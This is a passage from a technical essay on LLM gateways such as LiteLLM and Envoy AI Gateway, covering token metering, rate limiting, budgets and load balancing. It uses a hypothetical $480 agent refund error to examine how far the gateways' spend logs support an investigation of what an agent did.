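The launch post also describes an early plan to use the gateway for investigations. Cloudflare hoped that organisations would eventually send all their employees' AI traffic through it. The gateway could then log what people sent, block an employee from pasting a secret key into ChatGPT, and flag suspicious requests for the organisation to investigate. Such a log is much closer to an audit record than a cost report is. But the organisation would be investigating an employee, and the event of interest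 would be the request itself. If someone leaks a key to a chatbot, the harm occurs when the text leaves the company, which a gateway can record directly. It can't directly record a refund issued by an agent, because the payment happens elsewhere.

Established API products followed in the first half of 2024, when Kong added AI functions to its gateway and Microsoft added token limits and token metrics to Azure API Management. Language models made token counting necessary because limiting requests was no longer an adequate way to limit cost. "Built for billing" is also misleading for these products, because much of their machinery was older than token pricing and the companies adapted it to count tokens.

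### How accurate "built for billing" is

Cost was the most common concern among these products, but few of them started with it. Helicone began with logging, LiteLLM with translation and failed calls, and MLflow's gateway with credentials. Cloudflare emphasized cost from launch, alongside visibility and reliability. The products' launch texts describe ways for a company to see, reduce or limit its spending. This is better called "cost control" than "billing", since none of the texts describes a system for issuing invoices.

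These tasks require different data, so they affect the logs differently. A rate limit needs only a counter that the gateway can discard after a minute. Dividing last month's spending between teams requires a lasting record of usage, but a total for each key is enough. Caching also saves money, but the gateway has to store the model's responses, at least temporarily, to reuse them. Debugging usually requires the text of prompts and responses, which is why Helicone stored it from early on.

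Later descriptions make the group look more uniform than it was. MLflow's developers put off usage tracking in 2023, but a later product page, *AI Gateway for LLMs and Agents*, lists tracking token costs by team as a common use. Budgets came even later. In *Control LLM Spend with AI Gateway Budget Alerts and Limits*, Hirata introduces them as a new feature and explains that users had previously needed outside monitoring or manual checks to catch runaway costs. A reader of only these pages could easily conclude that Databricks had built the gateway to track spending.

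The phrase best fits LiteLLM's proxy, from October 2023 onwards, and fits Helicone worst. It is partly right for Cloudflare. It is right about MLflow's early interest in limits but wrong about its records, because the gateway at first had no usage reports that anyone could use for billing.

Agents played only a small part in these developments. OpenAI introduced function calling, its first built-in form of tool calling, in June 2023. LiteLLM's proxy accepted function definitions by August, so an application could send a model's proposed actions through it, but the proxy's roadmap focused on keys, projects and spending. Among the launch texts, only Langfuse's mentioned a view of tool usage, and Langfuse got its data from the application.

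## How gateways count tokens, enforce limits and balance load

A gateway can do most of its cost control without storing records of individual requests. It needs some information about each one, such as its size or whether it failed, but often only for a few seconds. Which of these facts the gateway logs, and how accurately, determines what an investigator can find months later.

Two open-source gateways, LiteLLM and Envoy AI Gateway, have documentation detailed enough to show how they work. Envoy AI Gateway builds on Envoy, a proxy that many companies already use for ordinary network traffic. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026), engineers at Bloomberg took the problem to Envoy's developers in the summer of 2024, and the project released version 1.0 in June 2026. It was renamed Agent Router in September, though its guides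 still use the old name.

### Calculating the cost

When a response arrives, the gateway looks for the provider's usage counts. Providers format these counts differently, so LiteLLM converts them to OpenAI's format. LiteLLM's *Usage* lists the fields in this format as prompt (input) tokens, completion (output) tokens and their total. The gateway then uses the model's price to calculate the cost and adds it to the key's total. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, it also adds the cost to the totals for any user or team the key belongs to.

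The calculation is a sum over classes of token:

cost = Σ (n_c × p_c)

where n_c is the number of tokens in class c and p_c is the price of one such token. Input and output are separate classes because output usually costs more. Many providers also charge less for input they have recently processed and still hold in a cache, which matters for agents because they resend the same long instructions at every step.

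The classes must not overlap. Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens, cached input $0.20 and output $10. A request has 10,000 input tokens, of which 8,000 came from the cache, and the model writes 500 tokens in response. The cost is

(2,000 × $2 + 8,000 × $0.20 + 500 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.0106.

If the gateway charged all 10,000 input tokens at the full price and then charged for the cached ones again, it would get $0.0266, two and a half times the correct amount.

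One of the examples in Envoy AI Gateway's documentation appears to contain this mistake. The gateway lets administrators write their own formula for how much a request counts towards a limit. The example in *Usage-based Rate Limiting* subtracts cached tokens from the input, then adds them back at a tenth of their weight. An example in *Quota Policy* has the same stated aim, but it adds a tenth of the cached tokens without subtracting them first. If the input count includes cached tokens in both cases, as the subtraction in the first guide implies, the second formula gives them a weight of 1.1. Because that formula also multiplies output tokens by six, the request above would use 13,800 units of quota, when the intended figure is 5,800.

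Correcting such an error afterwards requires the separate token counts and the prices that applied at the time, not just the final cost. The counts come from the provider, and Envoy's *AI token usage (proto)*, a data format still under development, warns that Envoy doesn't verify them. The format keeps the provider's total next to the sum of input and output tokens, so a reader can see when the two differ.

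LiteLLM's first cost log, in October 2023, made no entry when the cost calculation failed. In the current version, according to LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking*, a request for a paid model that comes out at $0 still gets a row in the spend log, where the gateway stores records of requests to calculate and assign their cost. LiteLLM also writes a warning and increases an error counter so that the administrator notices the missing price. When a record has no key, the daily reports put its cost under "unattributed", so the total is still right but the report can't show who made the request.

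A gateway often has to read far more than it keeps to find the token counts. Alibaba Cloud documents a gateway plugin that holds the entire request body in memory while it extracts the token counts, model name and timing for the metrics and access log. If a body exceeds its allotted memory, the gateway rejects the request. The plugin would therefore process the full text of a customer's complaint about a missing order, but log only the size from that text.

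A gateway needs to estimate token counts before the model has responded, and also when a response contains no usage counts. It can run the text through a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but this takes time, and different models split text differently. DeltaLLM, a smaller gateway, assumes one token for every four characters of the request body. For uploaded files it falls back to a minimum of one token. These estimates are good enough to decide whether to let a request through, but too rough for billing.

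### Usage counts for streamed responses

Applications often stream a response, showing each piece of text as the model produces it. This made metering harder, because for some time OpenAI supplied usage counts only for non-streamed responses. In the May 2024 blog post *OpenAI cookbook*, Willison (2024) welcomed a new option that added the counts to streamed responses. Before that, a gateway had to reassemble the pieces and count the tokens itself, or go without a count.

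With the option on, OpenAI sends one extra piece just before the end of the stream. LangChain's *ChatCompletionStreamOptions* describes it as containing the usage for the whole request and no text. The application has to ask for this piece, but its developers may have no interest in the gateway's accounts. AWS's gateway therefore adds the option to the request if a token limit is active and the application has left it out. This cost control changes the request, but it shouldn't affect the model's answer. LangChain leaves the option off by default when a developer connects to an address other than OpenAI's, because many services that copy OpenAI's interface don't support it.

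The usage counts come at the end of a stream, so an interrupted stream has none. According to a reply in *Usage stats now available when using streaming with the Chat Completions API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, if the client closes the connection, OpenAI should soon stop generating and charging for text, but the client never receives the piece with the usage. An agent's software could read a complete tool call from the stream, close the connection and issue the refund. The gateway would have no usage count for the request in which the model proposed the refund.

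Envoy publishes usage only when a stream ends cleanly. If some of the usage data was malformed or cut short, it labels the counts partial, and an accountant can treat them as a lower limit. If it found usage data but couldn't get a count from it, it publishes a record of the failure. If a response supplied no usage data, it publishes nothing, so an investigator who relies on this data alone can't distinguish that request from one that never happened.

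### Rate limits

The simplest way to limit a team to 60,000 tokens a minute is a fixed window, which resets the count to zero at the start of each minute. MLflow's developers proposed a fixed window for limiting requests. With this method, though, a team could use 60,000 tokens at 14:05:59 and another 60,000 at 14:06:01, which is twice the limit in two seconds.

A sliding window counts the tokens used in the 60 seconds before each request arrives. For an exact count, the gateway has to store the time and size of every request in that period. An approximate version needs less memory because it stores only the totals for the current and previous minutes and assumes that use was even across the previous minute. If a team used 40,000 tokens in the previous minute and has used 10,000 in the first 15 seconds of this one, the window still covers three-quarters of the previous minute, so the estimate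 is 10,000 + 0.75 × 40,000 = 40,000.

The third common method is the token bucket. The name is older than language models, and the "tokens" were originally units of permission to send traffic, but in an LLM gateway they can be the model's tokens. The bucket has a maximum size and refills at a steady rate. Each request takes tokens out, and the gateway rejects a request if too few are left.

Take a bucket that holds 60,000 tokens and refills at 1,000 a second:

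1. The bucket is full when a request arrives. The gateway estimates the input at 1,000 tokens, and the application has capped the output at 8,000. The gateway reserves 9,000, leaving 51,000.
2. The response takes four seconds. In that time the bucket gains 4,000 tokens and reaches 55,000.
3. The provider reports that the request used 5,600 tokens. The gateway returns the other 3,400, which brings the bucket to 58,400.
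4. After another 1.6 seconds the bucket is full again.

At any point in this sequence the gateway needs only the level of the bucket and the time of its last update. It can work out the present level from those:

level now = min(60,000, last level + 1,000 × seconds since then)

A full bucket is in the same state as one that nobody has used, so the gateway can delete its entry and create a new full bucket when the next request comes. Even an empty bucket refills in 60 seconds, so the gateway can let any entry expire after a minute without activity, leaving no trace of the request, its 5,600 tokens or the team's identity. For agentgateway, another open-source gateway, the guide *Rate limit token budgets* notes that the bucket needs no database, while budgets for individual keys do need one.

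| Method | What the gateway stores | When it can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One total for the current minute | At the end of the minute |
| Exact sliding window | The time and size of each recent request | One minute after each request |
| Approximate sliding window | Totals for the current and previous minutes | After the following minute |
| Token bucket | The level and the time of the last update | Once the bucket would be full |

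The bucket above allows 60,000 tokens a minute in the long run, but a team that starts with a full bucket can use 120,000 in the first minute, because it can use both the 60,000 already in the bucket and the 60,000 added during that minute. Traefik's *Token Rate Limit & Quota* recommends a bucket where short bursts are acceptable and a sliding window for hard caps on spending.

Gateways also differ over whether to reserve tokens in advance. Fairvisor's *LLM Token Limiter* reserves a pessimistic estimate and returns the unused tokens, as in the example. A beta feature in LiteLLM applies the same idea to separate input and output limits. In LiteLLM's *[Beta] Separate ITPM / OTPM Rate Limits*, the limit is 100,000 output tokens a minute, and a request sets no cap on its output. LiteLLM reserves a quarter of the limit, 25,000 tokens, and the model then uses 150. Until the response arrives, only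 three more such requests can run.

If a request fails, LiteLLM returns the whole reservation, so the counter keeps no trace of the request. If a response contains no usage, the reservation stays in place until the minute ends. Extra tokens count toward the minute in which the response finished, so a call that runs from 12:00:59 to 12:01:20 can add to the 12:01 total. This is harmless for enforcing a limit, but it makes the counter an unreliable record of when requests ran.

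Envoy AI Gateway's usage-based limits, by contrast, count tokens only after the response. Administrators following its guide set the request itself to count as zero toward the limit, so the check before a call can only compare earlier usage with the limit. With the guide's example limit of 1,000 GPT-4 tokens an hour, a user who has already used 990 could still send a request that uses 5,000. AWS, which estimates only the input in advance, also warns that usage may temporarily exceed the limit.

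Large organisations run several copies of a gateway, which need a shared count, usually kept in Redis, a fast in-memory data store. Alauda's *Configuring Token Quotas* explains that Envoy AI Gateway needs Redis because each copy's own limiter can't handle a cost known only after the response. In LiteLLM, if Redis fails, each copy goes back to keeping its own count, so a key with a limit of two requests a minute can make two through every copy. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, administrators can have the gateway reject requests when it can't check the shared count, but this is off by default. Even when Redis works, the copies synchronise every hundredth of a second and their counts don't match exactly. In a test with three copies and 100 requests a second, LiteLLM found an error of up to 10 requests.

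Configuration can also keep a limit from being enforced. In Envoy AI Gateway, if the model name in a quota doesn't match the name in the routing rule, the gateway silently ignores the quota. Administrators can run some quotas in a "shadow mode", where the gateway checks requests against the quota but never blocks them. A successful request in the log is therefore poor evidence that a quota was being enforced.

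### Budgets

A budget may run for a month, so its total has to persist across restarts, and LiteLLM keeps budget totals in a database. If an administrator sets an overall budget but provides no database, the gateway logs a warning at startup and lets requests through regardless of the budget.

Before sending a request, LiteLLM estimates its maximum cost and reserves that amount. When the response arrives, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost. To avoid reading the database for every request, LiteLLM checks a copy of the total spend in Redis and updates the database in the background. If Redis restarts from an old snapshot, the copy may be too low, and a key could exceed its budget until LiteLLM corrects the copy. The default settings catch the most common form of this problem, but for a hard limit, an administrator has to turn on a stricter check against the database.

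A gateway cannot reserve budget for every request. Providers accept large batches of requests in a file, and the gateway receives only the file's identifier, so it cannot count the tokens in the prompts. LiteLLM records the cost when the batch finishes, and by then a team could be well over its budget.

A budget requires only a running total, a cap and the date of the next reset. LiteLLM has a command that resets the spending of every key and team to zero but keeps the spend log "for Auditing Purposes". "Auditing" here probably means checking the accounts. The log could also help someone find out what an agent did, but only as far as it happens to record the relevant facts.

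### Choosing where to send a request

A gateway may have several deployments of the same model, at different providers, in different regions or under different accounts. When it routes a request, it skips any that failed recently. LiteLLM calls this temporary exclusion a cooldown. The gateway can then choose at random from the rest, or prefer the fastest or least busy.

The data for this is compact. For each deployment, the gateway needs its address and credentials, the time at which a cooldown ends, and perhaps recent usage and speed. It doesn't have to keep past response times to track speed. A moving average will do, for example

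new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest time.

If the average was 800 milliseconds and the latest response took 1,800, the new average is 900 and the gateway can discard the 1,800 figure. A streamed response has two measures of speed, the wait for the first token and the rate at which the rest arrive. Apache SkyWalking's *Agent Router (formerly Envoy AI Gateway) Monitoring*, a guide for an open-source monitoring system, includes both.

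LiteLLM's *Redis Sizing* lists router and cooldown state among the data that copies of the gateway share through Redis. But LiteLLM's *Production Best Practices* recommends the default balancing method, a simple shuffle, for busy systems, because balancing by usage requires extra lookups before each request. Busier gateways may therefore use less information to balance load than quieter ones do.

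When a deployment fails, the gateway may fall back to a different model, which may handle a refund request differently. An investigator would therefore want to know which model served the request. LiteLLM's spend log records both the underlying model and the group of models that served the request, and it can also record the group that the application first asked for. The documentation explains these fields in terms of cost reports, since grouping by the model that served each request would split one application's spending in two, but they are just as useful for establishing which model proposed an action.

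Access logs supply some of the same information. The sample entry in Envoy AI Gateway's *Access Logs With AI/LLM/MCP Metadata* records a request to GPT-4o mini that took 1,526 milliseconds, with 15 input tokens, 7 output tokens, a success code and the network address of the server that answered. This covers much of the time, place and source information that AU-3 requires for the model request. However, the administrator has to configure the token fields, and the entry doesn't include the text of the input or output.

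Retries make the log harder to read. LiteLLM counts every attempt to reach a provider as a separate request. If two deployments fail and a third succeeds, an investigator might count three requests and conclude that the agent had asked three times, when it had asked only once.

### Writing the log

LiteLLM collects spending updates in memory and writes them to a database in batches, every 10 seconds by default, so users don't have to wait for a write before getting each response. Its production guide recommends 60 seconds, because writing after every request overloads the database. At that interval, a gateway handling 100 requests a second could have updates for as many as 6,000 requests waiting in memory.

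A 2024 version of LiteLLM's guide *Best Practices for Production* reports that moving the writing of spend logs to a separate server improved the median response time by 70% in testing. Even a log of keys, models, token counts and latency was apparently a considerable burden. The current version warns that prompts and responses produce the largest database writes, and that one large write can use so much memory that the operating system kills a gateway with too little to spare. Operators therefore have a reason to leave prompts and responses out of the logs, since billing doesn't require them.

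When ten or more copies of the gateway try to update the same team's total at once, they can also block one another, which is called a deadlock. LiteLLM's *High Availability Setup (Resolve DB Deadlocks)* describes a remedy. Each copy puts its updates in a queue in Redis. One copy then obtains a lock, adds the updates together and writes them to the database in a single transaction. If three requests cost a team 2, 1 and 4 cents, the transaction adds 7 cents to the team's total. The total is still accurate, although the combined update doesn't include the three separate amounts.

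LiteLLM also keeps daily totals. In one example from its documentation, a user made 11 requests on 27 March 2025, with 111 input tokens and 1,711 output tokens, at a cost of $0.0177072. These totals are enough for a monthly report, but one can't recover the individual requests from them or tell what time of day they were made.

Administrators can stop LiteLLM from recording individual requests and still keep these daily totals. LiteLLM's *v1.65.4 stable* release notes list a change so that the setting that turns off spend logs no longer affects daily totals, "as they're unrelated". LiteLLM's *Database Sizing* suggests turning off the logs if nobody needs the individual rows in the gateway's own interface and other logging tools hold the cost data. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* describes a milder option, which removes chosen details from the stored rows but still passes them to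 the budgets and daily totals.

Searching a database with more than a million spend-log rows can slow down requests to the models, so LiteLLM has a separate guide for databases of that size, *Using at Scale (1M+ rows in DB)*. At 100 requests a second, a gateway would reach a million rows in under three hours. The guide recommends exporting the logs to cloud storage and analysing them there, then optionally turning off the database log. An organisation that follows these steps in order may end up with a better archive than before, but one that only turns off the log will be left with just totals.

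Administrators can also set a period after which LiteLLM deletes old rows. For billing, it makes sense to delete them soon after the month's accounts are closed, but someone may not discover an agent's mistaken refund until much later.

### Lost and missing records

Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 requests a day at an average cost of one cent, and a crash destroys the records of 50 of them. The day's accounts would miss about 50 cents out of $1,000, which hardly anyone would look into. But if one of those records covered the disputed refund, the investigator would no longer have the record they need.

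Losing records also usually does less harm to a gateway's operator than it did to an internet provider that used RADIUS to charge by use, because an LLM gateway more often divides up a bill from the model provider, which keeps its own count. If the two counts disagree, LiteLLM advises administrators to align the time periods and compare each class of token, then decide whether the cause is missing records, the formula or a wrong price. A missing row does more harm to a company that uses the gateway to charge its own customers. The company can still tell from the provider's invoice that something is missing, but not which customer or agent was responsible for the usage.

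Billing and refund investigations tolerate different errors. A wrong price can ruin a bill without affecting a refund investigation. Leaving a request out of the log doesn't change the bill if the request cost nothing, as is the case for many failed requests.

LiteLLM records failed requests in its database by default, but the production guide advises turning this off because errors from a long provider outage can make the spend log much larger. The guide recommends sending errors to a separate logging system instead. This is sensible, but an investigator who has only the spend log could miss an agent's repeated failed attempts.

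Requests that the gateway rejects may leave even less of a record. LiteLLM's *Server Tuning* describes an optional cap on how many requests each gateway process handles at once. A full process refuses further requests before checking their keys, so the spend log can't link the refusals to anyone. LiteLLM separately counts everything the gateway answered, including early rejections, and warns that this count won't match the spend log's. It requeues and retries failed writes of this separate count, and writes out the queue during an orderly shutdown. It can't do this if the operating system kills the process outright.

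Database failures can also affect the record of who made a request. LiteLLM has an option, meant only for private networks, to keep serving requests when it can't reach the database. If it can't look up a key, it lets the request through under a restricted general-purpose identity. Writes to the spend log fail or wait until the database returns. The option keeps a customer-service agent running through an outage, but requests from that period may be logged only as coming from an internal user, with no record of which one.

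An interrupted response leaves a different kind of gap in the logs. When LiteLLM replaces or restarts one of its processes, it gives requests in progress 30 seconds to finish by default and then cancels them. A streamed response then stops with no error or end marker, so the application may mistake it for a complete one. The provider may charge for the text it has generated, and the agent may act on the incomplete text. To understand what happened, an investigator would need to know that the response was incomplete and how much of it arrived, and a token count, even if there is one, doesn't show either.

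SkyWalking, which can collect access logs from Envoy AI Gateway, is the clearest case of cost deciding which records are kept. Its default rules keep every error, but they keep successful model requests only if they used 10,000 tokens or more, a threshold meant to detect unusual costs. For requests to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside software, they keep only errors. An administrator can change these rules, and the gateway's own access log may still contain the missing entries. But if the online shop relied on SkyWalking's defaults, and its agent used 900 tokens to send 40 dollars to the wrong customer, SkyWalking would drop the log entry because the request returned no error and used fewer than 10,000 tokens.

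## What the first spend logs recorded and left out, 2023 to 2024

SkyWalking's default rules can drop the entry for a refund, but a gateway can also log every request and still leave out most of what an investigator needs. LiteLLM's spend log is a good example because its developers published each change to it. In October 2023, LiteLLM's cost file contained only times, model names and amounts. In January 2024, the developers added a database table called LiteLLM_SpendLogs, with one row for each request.

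### How the table changed

The working draft of the table in LiteLLM's *(v0 ) working* already had fields for the messages sent to the model, the model's response and the cost, but no separate field for the virtual key, one of the first things one would expect in a table for assigning costs.

By the time the developers merged the table into the main code, LiteLLM had added the key as a 14th field. Once a response was complete, the gateway calculated its cost and wrote a row in the table. A general-purpose function assembled 13 of the fields, and the billing code then added the cost. According to a comment in the code, the developers meant to use the same function for other logging destinations, including Langfuse and Amazon's S3 storage. The spending table contained whole conversations probably because this function was written to describe requests in general.

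NewReleases' *github BerriAI/litellm v1.18.12*, a copy of LiteLLM's release notes, includes a sample row from 18 January 2024. Someone asked a Cohere model what it was, and the model replied that it was an AI chatbot trained by Cohere. The row contains the question, the answer, the token counts (7 input and 31 output), the cost ($0.0000725), and start and end times about 1.4 seconds apart. If the online shop's agent had proposed a refund through this version of the gateway, the log would have included the proposal.

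LiteLLM stored this text for only about a week. The notes for version 1.19.0, from about 24 January, list a fix to "stop logging messages, response in SpendLogs", with no reason given. The developers may have been concerned about customers' private text or the size of the database. The word "fix" suggests they thought the text should not have been in the table, although developers often use the word loosely.

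A code change from about March 2024, LiteLLM's *build(spend-logs): separate server for writing spend logs to db*, lists the columns that the table had by then. Here they are next to the January fields, grouped by purpose:

| Purpose | January 2024, as first merged | About March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | `spend`, `usage` (2) | `spend`, `total_tokens`, `prompt_tokens`, `completion_tokens` (4) |
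| Attribution | `api_key`, `user` (2) | `api_key`, `user`, `team_id`, `end_user`, `request_tags` (5) |
| Routing | `model`, `call_type` (2) | `model`, `call_type`, `api_base` (3) |
| Timing | `startTime`, `endTime` (2) | `startTime`, `endTime` (2) |
| Caching | `cache_hit` (1) | `cache_hit`, `cache_key` (2) |
| Content and settings | `messages`, `response`, `modelParameters` (3) | None |
| Identifier of the request | `request_id` (1) | `request_id` (1) |
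| Mixed | `metadata` (1) | `metadata` (1) |
| Total | 14 | 18 |

The `call_type` field gives the kind of request, such as a chat completion, and `api_base` gives the address of the service that ran the model. The `modelParameters` field held the optional settings sent with a request. Some fields could go in more than one group, but the overall change is clear. Cost and attribution accounted for four of the 14 fields in January and nine of the 18 in March, while the content fields disappeared.

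The developers also used the table to check spending. In an early 2024 code change by LiteLLM, one test sent a request through the gateway, found its row, recalculated the cost from the token counts and looked up the spending on the key. A comment above the table in a 2025 copy of the schema, Hugging Face's *test3 / litellm /proxy /schema.prisma*, describes its purpose as "View spend, model, api_key per request".

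Even so, the table contained more than cost reports needed. LiteLLM once had code for copying the spend log to ClickHouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data. LiteLLM's *Merge remote-tracking branch 'origin/main'* later deleted that code. The copy had 15 columns, but the reports built on it covered only daily spending, spending by model, and the five keys with the highest spending. These reports need just four columns: the cost, start time, model and key. A response's end time is useful for finding slow requests, but it doesn't affect the price of a token.

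An organisation that had connected LiteLLM to another service might still have had the conversation text that was missing from the spend log. LiteLLM could send messages and responses to Langfuse, and later added a setting that withheld the text but still sent other facts about the request. LiteLLM's *supabase integration* describes a similar connection to Supabase, a hosted database service, for seeing costs and logging responses. LiteLLM eventually made it possible to store messages and responses in the spend log again, but its *v1.59.0* release notes describe this as an option that is off by default.

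### Three rows for a $480 refund

Suppose the online shop's gateway has the 18-column table. A customer asks for a refund on a $48 kettle, and the shop's agent uses a model that costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The agent makes three requests:

1. The model reads the customer's message and proposes looking up the order. The application looks it up.
2. The model reads the order and proposes a refund, but gives the amount as $480. The application pays it.
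3. The model reads the result of the refund and writes a polite reply to the customer.

These are the columns that differ between the three rows in the spend log:

| `request_id` | `startTime` | `endTime` | `prompt_tokens` | `completion_tokens` | `total_tokens` | `spend` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatcmpl-01 | 14:02:07 | 14:02:11 | 2,000 | 150 | 2,150 | $0.00825 |
| chatcmpl-02 | 14:02:12 | 14:02:15 | 2,400 | 120 | 2,520 | $0.00900 |
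| chatcmpl-03 | 14:02:19 | 14:02:24 | 2,700 | 200 | 2,900 | $0.01110 |

The other 11 columns have the same values in every row. They identify the support team's virtual key, the employee who owns it, the team, the customer's label ("customer-3107"), the model, the provider's address and the type of request. The shop had turned caching off, its application sent no tags, and `metadata` mostly repeats the other columns.

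The log correctly records that the three requests cost $0.02835 in total. The shop has also lost $432, about 15,000 times as much. Someone who opens the log to find out why will want to know what the agent refunded, whether the refund went through, and who authorised it.

### What the rows establish

The rows are good evidence of model use. Someone used the support team's key three times in 17 seconds to call a particular model at a particular provider, and the model responded each time. The agent's software had little influence over these columns, because the gateway checked the key and recorded the times, and the token counts normally came from the provider. The software could have misreported all of this in its own logs.

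We can also infer a little about the conversation from the token counts, if we assume that the application resends everything so far with each request. The model read 2,000 tokens and wrote 150, so the next request should have contained about 2,150 tokens. It contained 2,400, so about 250 were new. By the same reasoning, about 180 new tokens arrived before the final request. The application could have run a tool each time and returned the result, but the counts would look the same if the customer had sent two more messages.

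Timing is more useful. If the application waited for the complete response before acting, and finished the refund before sending the next request, the refund took place between 14:02:15 and 14:02:19. An investigator can search the payment processor's records for those four seconds. If they show only one $480 refund, it is very likely the right one.

A busy shop might issue several refunds in the same four seconds, and the two sets of records have no identifier in common. The code that LiteLLM merged in January normally took `request_id` from the model's response, which the payment processor never receives. Even matching a row to the application's own log could be difficult. According to the notes that NewReleases copied, until version 1.18.12 the pieces of one streamed response could have different identifiers if the provider was not OpenAI or Azure. Matching by time also requires accurate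 clocks, which the Berkeley investigators didn't have.

A series of rows can show more than a single row. For example, 400 requests in ten minutes on a key that normally has 20 would suggest an agent was stuck in a loop, and the log would show when the loop started and which model the agent was using. An investigator can establish this without reading any of the text.

A missing row is much weaker evidence than an existing one. The January code needed a completed response to build a row, so a request that failed at the provider normally left none. If a row with the same identifier already existed, the code left it unchanged and added nothing, so it would not have recorded the reuse of a cached response that kept its original identifier. By March, the developers had written a separate server for the rows. It replied that it had "successfully stored" them while they were still only in memory,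 whereas a RADIUS accounting server has to store a record before acknowledging it.

An operator may also choose to leave the rows behind when moving to a new database. LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB*, a later guide, lists the spend log as optional in such a move, needed only to see historical data in LiteLLM's interface.

### Arguments

None of the three rows shows what the agent refunded. For the request in which the model proposed the refund, the log records a count of 120 output tokens. Those tokens could be a refund of $480 or $48, a search for another order, or a sentence asking the customer for a photograph of the kettle. The spend log doesn't even include the name of the tool, whereas Unix process accounting kept a command's name and left out its arguments.

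The cost doesn't reveal the size of the refund either. Some tokenizers treat any number of up to three digits as a single token, so proposals to refund 48 dollars and 480 dollars would have the same number of tokens and the same price. If the larger number did take one more token, it would add $0.000015 to the bill, which nobody could distinguish from the effect of slightly different wording.

Without the amount, the shop can't use this log to check a rule about large refunds, as Nian and colleagues' result on missing fields implies. The payment processor can supply the amount, but not the reason for it. The model may have misread the order, the order record may have contained the wrong price, or the model may have correctly proposed $48 and the application's code misplaced the decimal point before paying. The shop would fix each error in a different place, and to tell them apart it needs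 the text the model read and the arguments it wrote.

The version of the table that existed for about a week in January would have included the order record in its `messages` field and the tool call with the amount in its `response` field. Before LiteLLM removed those fields, an investigator could have used them to see at once whether the model had written 48 or 480.

The same fields could also have contained customers' private details, which every employee with access to the cost reports might have been able to read, so a shop might reasonably have preferred to keep such text out of a billing table. But the table stored each message whole, with no separate place for a tool's name or arguments, so the developers removed the refund amount along with the private details.

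### Outcomes

None of the 18 columns records success or failure. In the January code, a row implied that the model request had succeeded, because the gateway could write the row only after a model had responded. The refund was a separate event, so the row didn't imply that it had succeeded too.

The log could contain the same three rows if the payment processor had declined the refund or the application had paid it twice. The final reply's length, 200 tokens, is about right for either a confirmation or an apology.

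The January version would have helped less with this question. The messages in the final request would have included whatever the application sent the model about the refund, such as "refund of $480 completed". That is useful evidence, but it comes only from the application.

The shop could have made some use of the existing `request_tags` column, where the gateway stores any tags an application attaches to a request. When the model proposed a refund, the application had no result to put in that request's tags, but it could have tagged the next request with the payment processor's confirmation number. The investigator could then have matched the two sets of records by that number instead of by time.

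Some outcomes only become clear much later. A bank might reverse the refund after two days, or the customer might notice the mistake and return the money. By then the agent may have no reason to make another request that could mention the outcome. The January code left existing rows unchanged, which is a sensible way to avoid charging for a request twice, but it also prevented the gateway from adding a later outcome to the row.

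### Acting principals

The log has more columns for identity than for anything else, so one might expect it to show who authorised the refund. Five columns deal with attribution, but all of them are there to decide whose spending to increase. LiteLLM explains them in its current documentation:

| Column | Meaning | Value for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| `api_key` | A hash of the virtual key | The support team's key |
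| `user` | The internal user who owns the key | An employee in support |
| `team_id` | The team that owns the key | Customer support |
| `end_user` | The customer named in the request | customer-3107 |
| `request_tags` | Labels sent with the request | None |

The virtual key is the most reliable of these, because the gateway checks it before forwarding a request. But a valid key shows only that the sender had it, and LiteLLM's documentation from January 2024 also describes keys that give other people temporary access to the gateway. If a nightly script uses the same key as the support team's agent, the gateway will log requests from both under the same employee and team.

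An organisation can avoid much of this by giving each agent its own key, which also lets it track what each agent costs. The `api_key` column would then show which agent made each request, but not which version of the agent's instructions was in use or for whom the agent was acting. The key's owner may just be the employee who requested it months earlier.

The early log also put the keys at risk. The code hashed each key before storing it in `api_key`, so people could group the rows by key without being able to use it. But in the sample row from January, the `metadata` field includes the headers of the original request, one of which contains the key in plain text. Anyone who could read such a row could have copied the key, and the log would have attributed their requests to the key's owner.

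The hash in the `api_key` column of the sample row differs from the one in `metadata`, probably because the code hashed a value that was already a hash. An investigator who compared the two might have concluded that they belonged to different keys.

Customer labels are weaker evidence of who made a request than keys are because, as with Helicone's, the application supplies them. NewReleases' *github BerriAI/litellm v1.18.4* explains that the gateway tracked the cost for whatever user the request named, creating a record for that user if none existed. A typing error would therefore produce a new customer with a few cents of spending, and no error message. The sample row identifies the requester in two ways, with the joke name "litellm-is-awesome-user" in the main `user` column and the key owner's email address in `metadata`.

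In the January code, the `user` column held the label from the request, but in the current documentation it holds the owner of the key, and the label is in `end_user`. Someone who reads an old row using the current documentation could mistake a label that the application made up for an employee's name.

The labels soon affected rate limits as well as cost reports. A later release in 2024 let administrators set limits for each end user, according to NewReleases' *Minor Updates Made to DB Schema on this release*. This works well when the shop's own application sets the labels. But someone outside the shop who can choose their own label may be able to avoid the limit by changing it, and the log would then divide that person's requests among several invented customers.

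Even a correct label wouldn't show who authorised the $480. Customer 3107 asked for a refund on a $48 kettle but couldn't approve it. The key's owner may never have heard of the order. A manager might have let the agent make refunds without review, or a developer might have forgotten to set a maximum. Someone in support might have clicked "approve" without noticing the extra zero. That click would have come between the model's proposal and the agent's next request, so it wouldn't have passed through the gateway.

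Tags could again fill part of the gap. The example in LiteLLM's documentation has one tag for a job number and another for a task name. The shop's application could use a job number to link the three rows, which are otherwise connected only by the key, the customer's label and the times. It could also add an approval number to the request that follows the refund. An investigator would then know which approval to look up, but would still have to check it in the system where the manager gave it, since the application could attach any number.

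LiteLLM's database has a table called LiteLLM_AuditLog, which LiteLLM describes as a record of who changed the gateway's configuration and what they changed. The shop could use it to find out who had altered the support team's settings, but the table has no entry for the refund.

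## What gateways added for agents, 2024 to 2026

By early 2026 LiteLLM's spend log had grown from 18 columns to 32, according to the database schema that LiteLLM published with version 1.82.5. The 14 new columns, grouped by purpose, are:

| Purpose | Columns added after March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Content | `messages`, `response`, `proxy_server_request` |
| Agents and tools | `session_id`, `agent_id`, `mcp_namespaced_tool_name` |
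| Result of the request | `status` |
| Routing | `model_id`, `model_group`, `custom_llm_provider` |
| Timing | `completionStartTime`, `request_duration_ms` |
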